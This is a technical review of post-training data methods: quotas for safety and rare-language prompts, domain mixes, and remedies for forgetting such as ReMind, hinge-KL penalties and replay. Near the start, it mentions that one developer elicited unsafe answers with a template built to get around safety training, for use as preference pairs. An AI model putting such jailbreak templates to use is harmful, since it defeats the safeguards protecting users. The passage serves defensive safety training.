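### Quotas in preference data

When a developer buys labels for a reward model, 160 safety prompts give 160 labelled pairs. All of them affect training, because even easy pairs produce a small gradient, as in DPO. Reserving places for safety prompts before labelling is therefore more likely to help than reserving them for GRPO.

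The two responses still have to differ in a way that matters. If the policy refuses a dangerous request twice in nearly the same words, the label mostly records a preference about style. Nvidia avoided this by constructing the pairs, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), its report on an open model. For each harmful prompt, it paired a safe answer with an unsafe one, which it got by prompting directly or by using a template designed to get around safety training. For each harmless prompt, it paired a helpful answer with an unnecessary refusal. It generated candidates with five open models and picked one pair per prompt at random. Every safety prompt therefore gives the reward model a clear contrast, even if the policy would answer it perfectly each time.

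A quota of prompts for the policy can do harm if the reward model hasn't learned to judge responses to them. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, another Nvidia report, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made reinforcement learning unstable and sometimes caused it to collapse. Their reward model learned from preference pairs, many labelled by people. In early runs, including mathematics prompts at this stage lowered the score on a mathematics competition by 2%. For a rare language, this suggests applying the quota to the labelled pairs first, then adding the language to the policy's prompts once the reward model can judge responses in it.

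### Shares that developers use

Wang and colleagues set explicit rates for returning removed prompts in their RLVR stage for mathematics. After each pass over the data, they remove easy problems, which the model got right every time, and hard ones, which it got wrong every time. They then return the hard problems with 10% probability and the easy ones with 1% probability, because the model may have learned or forgotten them during the pass. About 90% of the training samples still carry a signal. They say the procedure makes accuracy more stable, but they report no comparison with other rates.

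In the worked example, these rates would do more for rare languages than for safety. After one pass, 51 of the 510 rare-language prompts with eight wrong answers would return, compared with about four of the 369 safety prompts with eight right answers. Wang and colleagues' mathematics stage also seems to have lasted only a handful of passes. If the 1% applies separately to each problem after each pass, a problem would have about a 5% chance of returning at least once in five passes. They also removed the penalty for moving away from an earlier model, so an easy problem that returns works only as a spot check.

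Non-English problems were removed before training began because they made the model more likely to mix languages in its reasoning. A return rate applies only to prompts in the pool, so it could not bring these problems into training.

*MiMo* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes a larger share. The developers store solved problems in a separate pool and draw each training problem from that pool with 10% probability. In the worked example, about 400 draws would come from the solved pool, including 27 safety prompts. The report says that removing solved problems altogether made training unstable in preliminary studies, but it gives no figures and tests no share besides 10%.

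Nvidia's later recipes set shares by domain:

- *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes RLVR with a fixed ratio of domains in every batch. Within each domain, the developers select prompts by pass rate, moving from easier to harder ones as training goes on. They had first removed every prompt that the starting model always got right.
- *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes 21 kinds of task trained together, including safety and chat. Prompts that ask for a quick answer with little reasoning make up 2% of the total at first and 1% later. Even so, the quick-answer mode improved across many benchmarks.
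- *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives the mix for one short stage as about 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output. The developers saw no loss on their benchmarks during this stage.
- *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the same method of mixing and ordering prompts as Nano, with safety and chat among the domains.

Fixed ratios matter because the domains differ so much in size. Nano's pool has about 135,000 science questions but only 690 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting. With proportional allocation and 128 prompts per step, an office task would come up about once every four steps. The fixed ratio prevents this, but the developers have to repeat the small sets more often.

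The Nano developers also compared their easy-to-hard order with random sampling and found that random sampling favoured easier tasks and kept the model from learning harder ones. They used the same domain ratios in both runs, so the result supports selecting by difficulty within a domain but doesn't test the ratios.

### Experiments that vary the mix

*Nemotron 3 Nano* and *Nemotron 3 Super* both report that RLVR on a single kind of task seriously reduced performance on other tasks, while training on all of them together gave steady gains. In *Olmo 3*, reinforcement learning on checkable instructions alone improved instruction following but lowered chat scores. Training on a mix achieved similar instruction-following scores and kept chat scores high.

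Wang and colleagues, by contrast, report that later stages rarely damaged earlier skills when they trained on one domain after another. But their 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, fell from 89.9 after training on human preferences to 86.3 after the instruction stage and 84.0 after the mathematics stage. They attribute most of the changes in the mathematics stage to noise and the choice of checkpoint.

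Mixing doesn't always increase refusals of harmful requests either. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning on one domain with fine-tuning on a mixture, using HarmBench, a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The starting model scored 52.8. The model trained only on mathematics scored 32.2, and its mixed counterpart scored 66.6. But the model trained only on tool use scored 89.1, and its mixed counterpart also scored 66.6. A model can score high by refusing too much, so the tool-use result may not mean that the model was safer in a useful sense.

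All these comparisons show that including a domain matters, but not how large its share should be. Two studies do vary the share of safety data.

*GR-SAP* (2026) tests safety-data shares from 0 to 30% during supervised fine-tuning on other tasks. With 10% safety data, the harmfulness score of an OLMo 2 model on adversarial prompts fell from 2.94% to 1.67% after training on school mathematics, and from 3.02% to 1.38% after training on harder mathematics. Larger shares often increased harmfulness. For a Llama 3 model trained on school mathematics, the score rose from 0.86% to 8.07% as the share approached 30%. The researchers suggest that the extra data adds noise and blurs what the model has learned about safety. That is possible, but the result is surprising and may depend on the quality of these safety examples.

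In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which studies a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers kept the amount of data fixed and set the share of unsafe prompts to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Only the 25% share kept successful attacks below 9%, unnecessary refusals below 10% and general usefulness above 81% at the same time. The experiment rules out very large shares more clearly than small ones, because the researchers tested no shares between 0 and 25%.

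Safety data can also weaken other skills. In a supervised fine-tuning experiment, *Olmo 3* added one kind of data at a time to a base mix. Adding safety data lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 29.0 to 27.0. The score on a small coding test fell from 23.2 to 14.0, and instruction following fell from 61.7 to 56.0. None of the eight benchmarks measures safety, so the average doesn't reflect any safety gains. Adding Aya, a multilingual collection, left the average almost unchanged at 29.1.

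For preference data, the Olmo 3 developers began with a nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 prompts and then tried changing the mix. Adding more code prompts lowered the coding scores. A larger quota may not help even the group it is meant for, so developers have to test its effect on that group as well as on everything else.

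## Does revisiting mastered prompts during training prevent the loss?

Revisiting mastered prompts reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent it. Researchers have tried three remedies within a single training run: giving the model the same prompts again, penalising changes to its answers on mastered prompts, and training it again on correct answers it gave earlier. All three usually raised accuracy in the researchers' own tests, which used RLVR on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and questions about images. Accuracy improved mostly on problems the model could solve only some of the time, so the tests are weaker evidence about easy everyday requests and refusals the model already gives reliably.

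### New answers to old prompts

ReMind, the method that Qin and colleagues propose, keeps a queue of mastered prompts. In their main experiment, each training step uses 256 prompts with eight rollouts each, and the queue works as follows:

1. When all eight answers to a prompt from the ordinary training stream are correct, ReMind adds the prompt to the queue with a probability of 25%.
2. Every fifth step, ReMind replaces up to 10% of the batch, or 25 prompts, with those at the front of the queue.
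3. The model writes eight new answers to each of them, and GRPO trains on these answers in the usual way.
4. A prompt with eight correct answers leaves the queue. Any other prompt goes to the back and waits for another review.

Reviews made up about 2% of all training prompts and took 3% of the total running time. They replaced new prompts, so the number of rollouts stayed the same.

Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on problems that a smaller model had failed in all four attempts. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks that combine images and text.

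| Training method | Without ReMind | With ReMind | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.25 | 64.06 | 3.81 |
| DAPO | 61.02 | 64.46 | 3.44 |
| VCRL | 63.42 | 64.96 | 1.54 |

VCRL selects prompts for informativeness by favouring those whose rewards vary. It beat GRPO by 3.17 points without any review, so this selection did no visible harm to the average score. Adding review improved the score further.

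With GRPO, the average was highest when reviews made up 2% of the prompts. It was 62.98 at 1%, 64.06 at 2%, 63.19 at 4% and 62.83 at 10%. Qin and colleagues suggest that larger review budgets displace too many new prompts.

Three further runs of GRPO with ReMind averaged 64.16, 64.16 and 64.21 across the benchmarks. The averages probably agree this closely by chance, because scores on individual benchmarks varied by up to 2.4 points between runs. If the benchmarks vary independently, the average should have a standard deviation of about 0.2. The 3.81-point gain over plain GRPO is far larger than that, although Qin and colleagues report only one run of plain GRPO.

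### How much of the gain comes from targeting mastered prompts?

Only about a fifth of reviews had mixed outcomes and so supplied a gradient. These made up roughly 0.4% of the training prompts, or one per step. A gain of nearly four points from so few prompts is surprising.

Two control runs help explain ReMind's gain. Like ReMind, both used 2% of the prompts for review, but they chose these at random. Choosing from all the prompts the model had already seen gave an average of 62.92, a gain 70% as large as ReMind's. Choosing only from mastered prompts gave 62.40. Most of the benefit therefore came from repeating earlier prompts of any kind, and restricting the repeats to mastered ones brought no advantage by itself. ReMind's rule for bringing back prompts on which the model had got worse may account for the rest.

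Training longer with GRPO did not match ReMind. GRPO reached 49.7% on the validation problems after two passes through the data, compared with 53.9% after one pass with ReMind.

Review also reduced forgetting. Under both methods, the model solved about 500 of the 700 validation problems at some point. By the end, it got about 190 of those wrong under GRPO and 155 with ReMind. Both counts include some problems the model missed by chance, but they suggest that review prevented about a fifth of the losses.

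Review hardly helped on the problems that most resemble easy everyday prompts. On the 87 problems that the starting model solved more than 90% of the time, review only recovered the 0.3 points of accuracy that plain GRPO had lost. It helped more on the 292 problems that the starting model solved at least once but no more than half the time, cutting the number left with no correct answer from 32 to 20.

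ReMind stops tracking a prompt once the model passes a review of it, although eight correct answers are weak evidence that the model will answer it reliably. In the later retest of prompts that had passed by step 200, the model trained with ReMind failed at least once on 11.5% of them, compared with 15.3% for plain GRPO. This comparison is biased in ReMind's favour, because the test included only prompts that its own model had passed. Returning passed prompts to the queue at random, within the same 2% budget, gave a score of 63.78, no better than leaving them out.

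*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) describes a similar scheme that moves solved problems to a separate pool and retests one of them every ten steps. In the 250-step experiment, no problem entered that pool, so none was retested.

### A penalty on change

*MCPO* tries to stop mastered prompts from slipping at all. For each token in the sampled answers to a mastered prompt, it measures the change in log-probability since the previous gradient step,

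d = log π_new(token) − log π_old(token),

and applies a penalty called the hinge-KL:

φ(d) = 0 if |d| ≤ δ,

φ(d) = k(d) − k(δ) if d > δ,

φ(d) = k(d) − k(−δ) if d < −δ,

where k(d) = eᵈ − d − 1. Averaged over tokens sampled from the older policy, k(d) estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The margin δ is 0.01. The training loss includes the average of φ over the mastered prompts in the batch, with a weight of 1.

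A drop in a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.895 brings no penalty, but a drop to 0.80 brings a penalty of about 0.0066. A rise from 0.80 to 0.90 brings about the same penalty, even though the answer is correct, because the penalty discourages change in either direction.

The penalty limits how fast the model changes, but not the total change. A token that loses 0.01 of log-probability at each of 100 steps loses 63% of its probability without incurring a penalty. The penalty also covers only prompts in the current batch. With about 17,000 training problems and 128 per step, each problem appears about once every 133 steps. Between appearances, its only protection is whatever carries over from other mastered prompts.

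*MCPO* also gives more weight to prompts that the model gets right more than half the time. The table shows the effect of each change separately for Qwen3-8B-Base on three mathematics competitions. Scores are average accuracy over eight answers per problem.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.0% | 30.8% | 84.4% |
| Extra weight only | 40.4% | 31.7% | 84.1% |
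| Hinge-KL only | 44.2% | 33.8% | 86.3% |
| Both | 44.6% | 33.3% | 86.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the hinge-KL. The tests are small, though. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and the gain of 4.6 points is 11 more correct answers out of 240. A 14-billion-parameter model also improved on all three competitions, by 1.6 to 2.9 points, so the gains are less likely to be due to chance.

Accuracy on mastered prompts one step later was generally higher and steadier than under DAPO, but it still fell slightly. When Qin and colleagues ran *MCPO* on their image-text problems, it scored 61.30, about one point above GRPO and 2.76 points below ReMind. ReMind is their own method, and MCPO's settings may not have suited the new task.

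### Training again on stored answers

Shen and colleagues store the model's correct answers as training goes on and keep raising their probability. At each step, they maximise

J_GRPO + λ · E[(1/|y|) log π(y|x)],

where J_GRPO is the usual objective, y is a stored correct answer to prompt x, |y| is its length in tokens and λ is 0.1. The added term is ordinary supervised training on the model's own past successes.

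To choose which answers to replay, they first draw a prompt with probability proportional to

(1 − p̃) · c,

where p̃ is the prompt's pass rate when GRPO last sampled it. The factor c falls to zero when a prompt is replayed and climbs back to 1 over the length of one pass through the data, so the same prompt doesn't come up again and again. They then pick one of its stored answers at random.

Under this rule, a mastered prompt, which the model last answered correctly eight times out of eight, gets a weight of zero. It is not replayed until ordinary training samples it again and the model makes a mistake. A prompt gets the highest weight if its latest group has no correct answers but a correct answer to it is in storage.

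The table compares standard GRPO against replay on held-out problems, in percentage points. Attained gain is again the rise to each prompt's best result, and unrecovered loss is the fall from that best result. The cryptarithms are sums in which letters stand for digits.

| Task and model | Unrecovered loss, standard / replay | Attained gain, standard / replay | Final accuracy, standard / replay |
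|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 / 2.4 | 92.6 / 92.6 | 93.4 / 96.6 |
| Cryptarithms, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.2 / 1.7 | 31.5 / 59.9 | 31.8 / 58.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 / 3.4 | 17.2 / 13.4 | 23.1 / 25.5 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B | 7.7 / 1.7 | 15.1 / 9.3 | 19.7 / 19.9 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.5 / 4.5 | 28.2 / 22.1 | 34.4 / 41.3 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.9 / 4.1 | 38.7 / 37.1 | 63.0 / 65.2 |
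| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.3 / 3.2 | 30.6 / 27.9 | 66.7 / 67.0 |
| Coding, Llama-3.2-3B | 9.1 / 6.6 | 45.8 / 42.4 | 60.5 / 59.6 |

Replay cut unrecovered loss in seven of the eight settings, by 13.0 points in the largest case. It also lowered attained gain in six, so some of the protection came with less learning. Final accuracy still rose in seven settings, though in two of them by less than half a point. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose in all eight.

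The cryptarithm results show why stored answers can matter. After standard training, the model solved 31.8% of the test puzzles both on average and at least once in 64 attempts, so it solved each puzzle either every time or never. On the training puzzles, the share with mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers, fell to almost zero. This left GRPO with almost nothing to learn from. Replay kept raising the probability of correct answers that the model had stopped producing, which brought back mixed groups and let learning continue.

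Replay needs no extra rollouts, but it needs more training computation. The replay and standard runs took the same number of gradient steps, but in most settings each replay step also trained on one stored answer for every two new ones. A standard run with the same total computation would have been a fairer comparison.

The rule also favours answers to hard problems, where a correct answer is most likely to be an accident. If a checker accepts a number with no working, as it did for the geometry problem described earlier, replay will train the model on that answer repeatedly.

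Shen and colleagues also tried storing past rewards instead of past answers. They compared each new answer's reward with the prompt's average over its last 64 or 128 answers, so that even a group of answers with identical rewards could supply a gradient. On coding, this improved accuracy over standard GRPO, but the model forgot considerably more than with replay.

### Which prompts each remedy reaches

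In the invented pool of 10,000 prompts described at the start, one pass would leave about 5,486 mastered prompts, including 369 safety prompts. A ReMind review of 25 mastered prompts would include fewer than two safety prompts on average, each with a 7.7% chance of revealing a mistake. The model would therefore get a correction on a safety prompt about once in eight reviews, or once every 40 steps. When a reviewed safety prompt reveals no mistake, ReMind only confirms that the model still passes it.

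*MCPO*'s penalty would apply to all 369 as they came up, without first needing a bad answer. This makes it the best suited of the three to safety prompts, where a developer would rather not wait for a failure. But the penalty stops protecting a prompt as soon as one sampled answer is wrong, because the prompt no longer counts as mastered.

Trajectory replay would give those 369 prompts no weight. It would help the rare-language group more, because about 90 of its 600 prompts would have at least one correct answer to store. After one pass, those 90 would make up about 4.6% of replay draws, roughly double their share after filtering. ReMind and the hinge-KL would skip them because the model hasn't mastered them.

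The remedies also differ once the model gets all eight answers to a mastered prompt wrong. ReMind keeps the prompt in the queue, but GRPO gets no gradient from it until the model happens to produce a correct answer. Only replay still provides a correct answer to train on. A developer could combine the three remedies, but none of them can protect a prompt that a filter removed before training began.

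### Penalties toward the starting model

Unlike the hinge-KL, the KL penalty in many GRPO recipes uses a fixed reference, the model before reinforcement learning, and usually applies to every prompt in the batch. It can preserve what the starting model could do, but it also penalizes anything the model has learned since, including new correct answers.

Shen and colleagues tested two strengths of this penalty. On mathematics, both strengths reduced the gain attained and still left more unrecovered loss than replay did. On coding, where the starting model could already solve most problems given 64 attempts, the stronger penalty preserved that ability but sharply limited further learning. At high learning rates, the penalty did not consistently prevent collapse, while training with replay remained stable.

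The penalty's direction also affects whether it can restore a lost answer. The usual version, reverse KL, uses answers sampled from the current policy, so it does little to bring back a correct answer that the policy has stopped producing. Forward KL uses answers sampled from the starting model, and minimising it raises the probability of those answers. It is therefore close to trajectory replay with a fixed store.

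Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, apply a forward KL penalty only to prompts the starting model already handles well. Before training, they sample eight answers per prompt. Prompts with at least six correct answers for Llama, or seven for Qwen, get the penalty. The rest get reward training instead.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries. The table shows its accuracy on Bird, the training task, and on Spider, a different set of database questions. The last column shows the average share of mathematics problems it solved at least once in 8 to 64 attempts. This training included no mathematics.

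| Training | Bird | Spider | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 73.0% | 52.4% |
| With reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.0% | 48.5% |
| With forward KL on solved prompts | 60.4% | 77.4% | 61.0% |

Applying forward KL to solved prompts kept the model's math performance at its starting level, while the ordinary penalty did worse than no penalty. This is some of the best evidence that keeping mastered prompts in training can protect an unrelated skill. However, it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the choice of prompts and how much from the type of penalty, because the ordinary penalty differed in both.

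A related experiment varied which prompts got the penalty, using a different divergence that also relies on the starting model's answers. Only 692 of 8,958 prompts had eight correct answers out of eight, but applying the penalty to just those prompts still gave 61.4% accuracy on Bird, compared with 60.0% for DAPO. The share of problems solved in 16 attempts was 73.5%, compared with 69.0% for DAPO. Applying both the penalty and the reward to every prompt lowered accuracy to 57.4%. Li and colleagues recommend the strict threshold of eight out of eight.

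### When there is no checker

All these tests used a program or an answer key to determine which prompts the model had mastered. Neither can check a response such as a polite message to a landlord, so adapting the remedies to preference data first requires another way to judge mastery.

A developer could turn a reward model's score into a pass or fail and use these labels to run ReMind's queue. *PS-PPO* (2026) makes a similar conversion for an internal estimate. It converts the score to a probability with a sigmoid and draws a pass or fail from that probability, but still trains on the original score. With such labels, the pass rate would depend on where the reward model's scores are centred, and a language that the model scores too high would look mastered when it isn't.

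When scores are continuous, eight good answers rarely get exactly the same score. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, scores between 4.00 and 4.02 can produce advantages as large as scores between 1 and 5. A mastered open-ended prompt may keep producing full-sized updates that mostly reflect noise in the reward model. A developer would need to set a minimum spread and treat any group below it as unanimous.

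Rubrics, which split quality into separate criteria, come closer to a checker, but passing every criterion isn't proof of mastery. In *RuACT* (2026), a more detailed judge found quality differences in 71% of cases where all the answers had met a criterion. The method splits each such criterion into narrower ones, keeps those that separate the current answers and divides the original reward weight among them. *RARE* (2026) reports that, as training went on, more and more of its initial criteria had given all eight answers full credit at least once. In comparisons from three checkpoints, updating the criteria improved the answers over the next 20 steps. Both methods give apparently mastered prompts a new signal by raising the standard. To detect forgetting, a developer would also have to keep testing the original criteria.

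For DPO, a developer could define mastery by the policy's own margin between the two responses. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) computes this margin for each pair, adjusted for length, and treats the quarter of pairs with the highest margins as easy. A version of ReMind could recompute the margins of easy pairs at intervals and train again on pairs whose margins had shrunk, without new answers or labels. But the margin depends only on the relative likelihood of the two responses, so it can stay the same while both become less likely and the model starts writing something worse.

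The hinge-KL penalty would be the simplest to adapt because it doesn't itself need a score. It needs a set of prompts to protect and answers worth preserving, and people could check those answers in advance for a few hundred safety prompts. If nobody checks them, the penalty will preserve bad answers as well as good ones.

*Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (2023) describes a counterpart to trajectory replay for preference training. It groups prompts and the model's answers into clusters by skill, picks the highest-scoring answers in each cluster and trains the model on them again. Clustering helps cover different skills, but the method depends on the reward model scoring answers correctly. For the Bodo prompt about hotwiring a car, the reward model gave the unsafe answer the higher score, so replaying the highest-scoring answer would teach the model to give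 dangerous help. Rare-language prompts and safety prompts therefore need stored answers that a competent speaker has approved.

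## Does replaying earlier preference data preserve old behaviour?

Replaying earlier data usually reduces forgetting when developers train a model over several rounds, but seldom eliminates it, and some kinds of replay can make behaviour worse. A round is one cycle of collecting labels and training on them, normally starting from the previous round's model. Much of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning and RLVR, although a few studies replay preference pairs.

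### What a new round does to old preferences

*Repeated post-training is not Self-improving* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that update a model's behaviour by repeatedly running DPO on new batches of preference data. The paper's test pipeline at Meta starts each round from the previous checkpoint and also uses that checkpoint as DPO's frozen reference copy.

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* reports how two such rounds affect Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when no old data are replayed. The score is the share of held-out pairs on which the model prefers the better response more strongly than it did before the first round, so 50% means no overall change.

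| Dataset | First round, then second | First objective after round one | First objective after round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |

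The model lost part of what it had learned about harmlessness from HH-RLHF but none of what it had learned from PKU-SafeRLHF, where the harmlessness labels gave a much stronger signal. Replay therefore has little to restore for PKU-SafeRLHF. The gradients of the old and new objectives were almost perpendicular, so there is little sign that the objectives directly opposed each other. The researchers measured this only in the adapter, a small set of added parameters that they trained instead of the whole model.

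### What developers can replay

Developers have at least four kinds of material to choose from:

- They can take old prompts, sample fresh responses and have someone label them again. The pairs then match what the model does now, but the labels cost as much as new ones.
- They can reuse old preference pairs as they stand. This costs nothing in labelling and keeps the original human judgements.
- They can add general instruction data, often from another developer. This is the usual choice for a company adapting someone else's model, because it rarely has the original training data.
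- They can have the model generate text before the new round begins and use that text to hold its behaviour in place.

Early preference training for chatbots already used replay. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, it interleaved gradients from pretraining text with the reinforcement learning updates to reduce drift, according to *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

### How much weight to give old data

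In each case, the training loss has the form that Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) use in *Forgetting in Language Models*:

L = L_new + λ · L_replay.

L_new is the loss on the new data, L_replay is the loss on the replayed data, and λ is the weight on L_replay. If a developer makes old examples a share ρ of each batch and averages the loss over the batch, the effect is the same as setting λ = ρ/(1 − ρ). A 10% share gives λ of about 0.11, and a 50% share gives λ = 1.

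The gradient formula from earlier shows how large λ has to be. Let g_new and g_old be the gradients of the two losses. After a small step with learning rate η, the loss on the old data changes by about

−η (g_new · g_old + λ‖g_old‖²).

The old loss doesn't rise as long as

λ ≥ −(g_new · g_old)/‖g_old‖².

Suppose the new and old gradients point slightly against each other, with a cosine of −0.2. The replay weight λ must then be at least 0.4 if the new gradient is twice as long as the old one, and at least 2 if it is ten times as long. Behaviour that the model has learned well gives short gradients, so it needs a larger replay weight to hold steady against the same new data. When the gradients are perpendicular, the formula gives a minimum λ of zero, but it doesn't account for the drift that builds up over many steps.

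A large λ usually slows learning on the new data. The slowdown is smaller when L_replay measures how far the model has moved from a frozen copy of itself, because that loss starts at zero and grows only as the model moves away from that copy. Marek and colleagues could therefore use λ = 10 in several experiments.

### Why old pairs go stale

DPO trains a model by comparing two fixed responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that after enough training, the model's own responses look nothing like them. Lowering the probability of a bad answer that the model no longer gives teaches it little, and the old pairs contain none of the mistakes it has since started to make.

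Fresh responses solve this only if their labels are reliable. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) notes that passing data through a learned preference model can't add information to the data. A reward model trained on the old pairs can apply the old judgements to new text but can't supply judgements people never made.

The policy may also already separate the two responses in an old pair. DPO gives such a pair little weight as long as the reference copy stays the same. Replacing the reference with the latest checkpoint resets the implied reward gap to zero. If the gap was 3, replay then pushes the two responses apart ten times as hard as before, although the model already ranks them correctly. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with HH-RLHF, the pairs with the largest margins before training reduced the model's general ability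 the most, which suggests that the stronger push could do damage.

Labelling guidelines change too. Suppose annotators in the first round preferred responses that flatly refused any question about medicines, and annotators in the third round prefer careful answers. Replaying the first-round pairs would train the model to refuse again. Developers would need to record which guidelines applied to each pair, and relabel or drop pairs that no longer fit the current guidelines.

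Old pairs still have one advantage over fresh ones for safety prompts the model has mastered. A pair collected when the model sometimes complied contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer, whereas two fresh responses may both be refusals.

### Answers from the current model

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) provides the main evidence that training on a model's current answers causes less forgetting. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models on one checkable task at a time and measured the average loss on other tasks, including two safety tests. The table gives the gain on the target task, then the loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

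| Model and target task | Supervised fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
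| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

The supervised runs used correct answers written by a larger Llama model, while the two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and REINFORCE, used answers that the model wrote during training. REINFORCE is the simpler of the two. With rewards of 0 and 1, it raises the probability of correct answers and ignores wrong ones, so it resembles supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model has just written. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO on most tasks, which suggests that GRPO's comparison of answers within groups isn't what prevents forgetting. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model also made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama learned to follow instructions.

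The answers have to come from a fairly recent version of the model. When Chen, Razin and colleagues had the starting model write all the answers in advance and kept the correct ones, supervised fine-tuning on them still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. A learning rate ten times lower also reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less of the target task.

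These experiments concern new data rather than replay, and none uses preference labels. If the result also holds for DPO, a round of training on the current policy's responses would do less damage to old behaviour than a round on another model's responses, leaving less for replay to repair.

In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to old prompts. They fine-tuned models on eight tasks in turn, from classifying financial statements to summarising meetings. Before each new task, the current model answered prompts from earlier tasks, and they replayed the highest-scoring answers. The table compares this with replaying the original reference answers, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The percentages give the replay budget as a share of one task's training set.

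| Replayed answers | Average loss on earlier tasks | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 points | 55.0% |
| Reference answers, 1% | 4.3 points | 62.6% |
| Best fresh answers, 1% | 2.3 points | 65.5% |
| Reference answers, 10% | 1.4 points | 66.1% |
| Best fresh answers, 10% | 0.7 points | 65.9% |
| Worst fresh answers, 10% | 3.5 points | 65.0% |

Even a 1% replay budget prevented most of the forgetting. Fresh answers helped most when the budget was small, and at 10% they gave no advantage in final accuracy. The lowest-quality fresh answers did more harm than the reference answers.

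The method picks prompts and answers together, and the highest-scoring answers come mostly from prompts the model handles well. It therefore fills the replay set with the kind of easy prompts that selection for informativeness drops. This is encouraging for replaying easy prompts, but the experiment can't separate the effect of easier prompts from that of better answers.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues also tried a version that needs no answer key and keeps the answers in which the model is most confident. It worked about as well on average but did worse on a set of arithmetic problems, where the model was confident in wrong answers. A model could also be confident in wrong answers in a rare language.

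### Text the model generates itself

Marek and colleagues do not need old prompts. In their simplest experiment, a model with two million parameters learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition one after another. With ordinary training, it completely forgot each earlier task. When it generated examples of the earlier tasks before each new one and trained on them along with the new task, it forgot nothing.

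They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Given only the marker that opens a text, the model wrote passages that looked like its pretraining data. During fine-tuning, they penalised changes in its token-by-token predictions on these passages. This almost eliminated the drop in performance on three tests of science and general knowledge.

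The penalty worked equally well on passages from another developer's pretraining data. But ordinary training on those passages caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes the model learn a new distribution of text, while the penalty only trains it to keep its predictions the same.

This protection has limits. A very small model trained on 17,000 tokens of text per parameter had too little capacity left to learn Spanish without losing some of its English, whatever the weight on replay. The generated passages included a research abstract, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. Such text will rarely contain a dangerous request followed by a refusal, and will contain little of any language the model seldom writes. To protect refusals, a developer would have to supply dangerous prompts and record the model's answers. None of the three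 tests measured refusals.

### Replaying preference pairs

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests replay on six preference tasks in sequence. The tasks include factual accuracy, as well as helpfulness and harmlessness from HH-RLHF, which has human labels. The researchers trained the model on each task with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. After each task, they added 20% of its pairs to a fixed-size store, discarding the oldest when it was full, and mixed the store into the next task's data.

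An AI judge scored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers. The last column shows how much the scores on the first five tasks changed between learning each task and finishing all six.

| Training | Final score | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no replay | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| With replay of old pairs | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| All six tasks at once | 57.0 | – |

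Plain replay closed about half of the gap in final score between training in sequence and training on everything at once, but the model still forgot. Other starting models forgot less, with Mistral losing 3.5 points and Llama 2.6.

LifeAlign makes two changes to plain replay. One is a loss that eases off on pairs the policy already separates:

L = −(1 − σ(d))² log σ(d),

where d is the implied reward gap. At d = 0, its gradient is about 60% as large as DPO's. At d = 3, it is about 150 times smaller, so an old pair has almost no effect until the model starts to lose it. The other change acts on the parameters. After each task, LifeAlign removes the minor components of the update and halves the part that overlaps with updates from earlier tasks.

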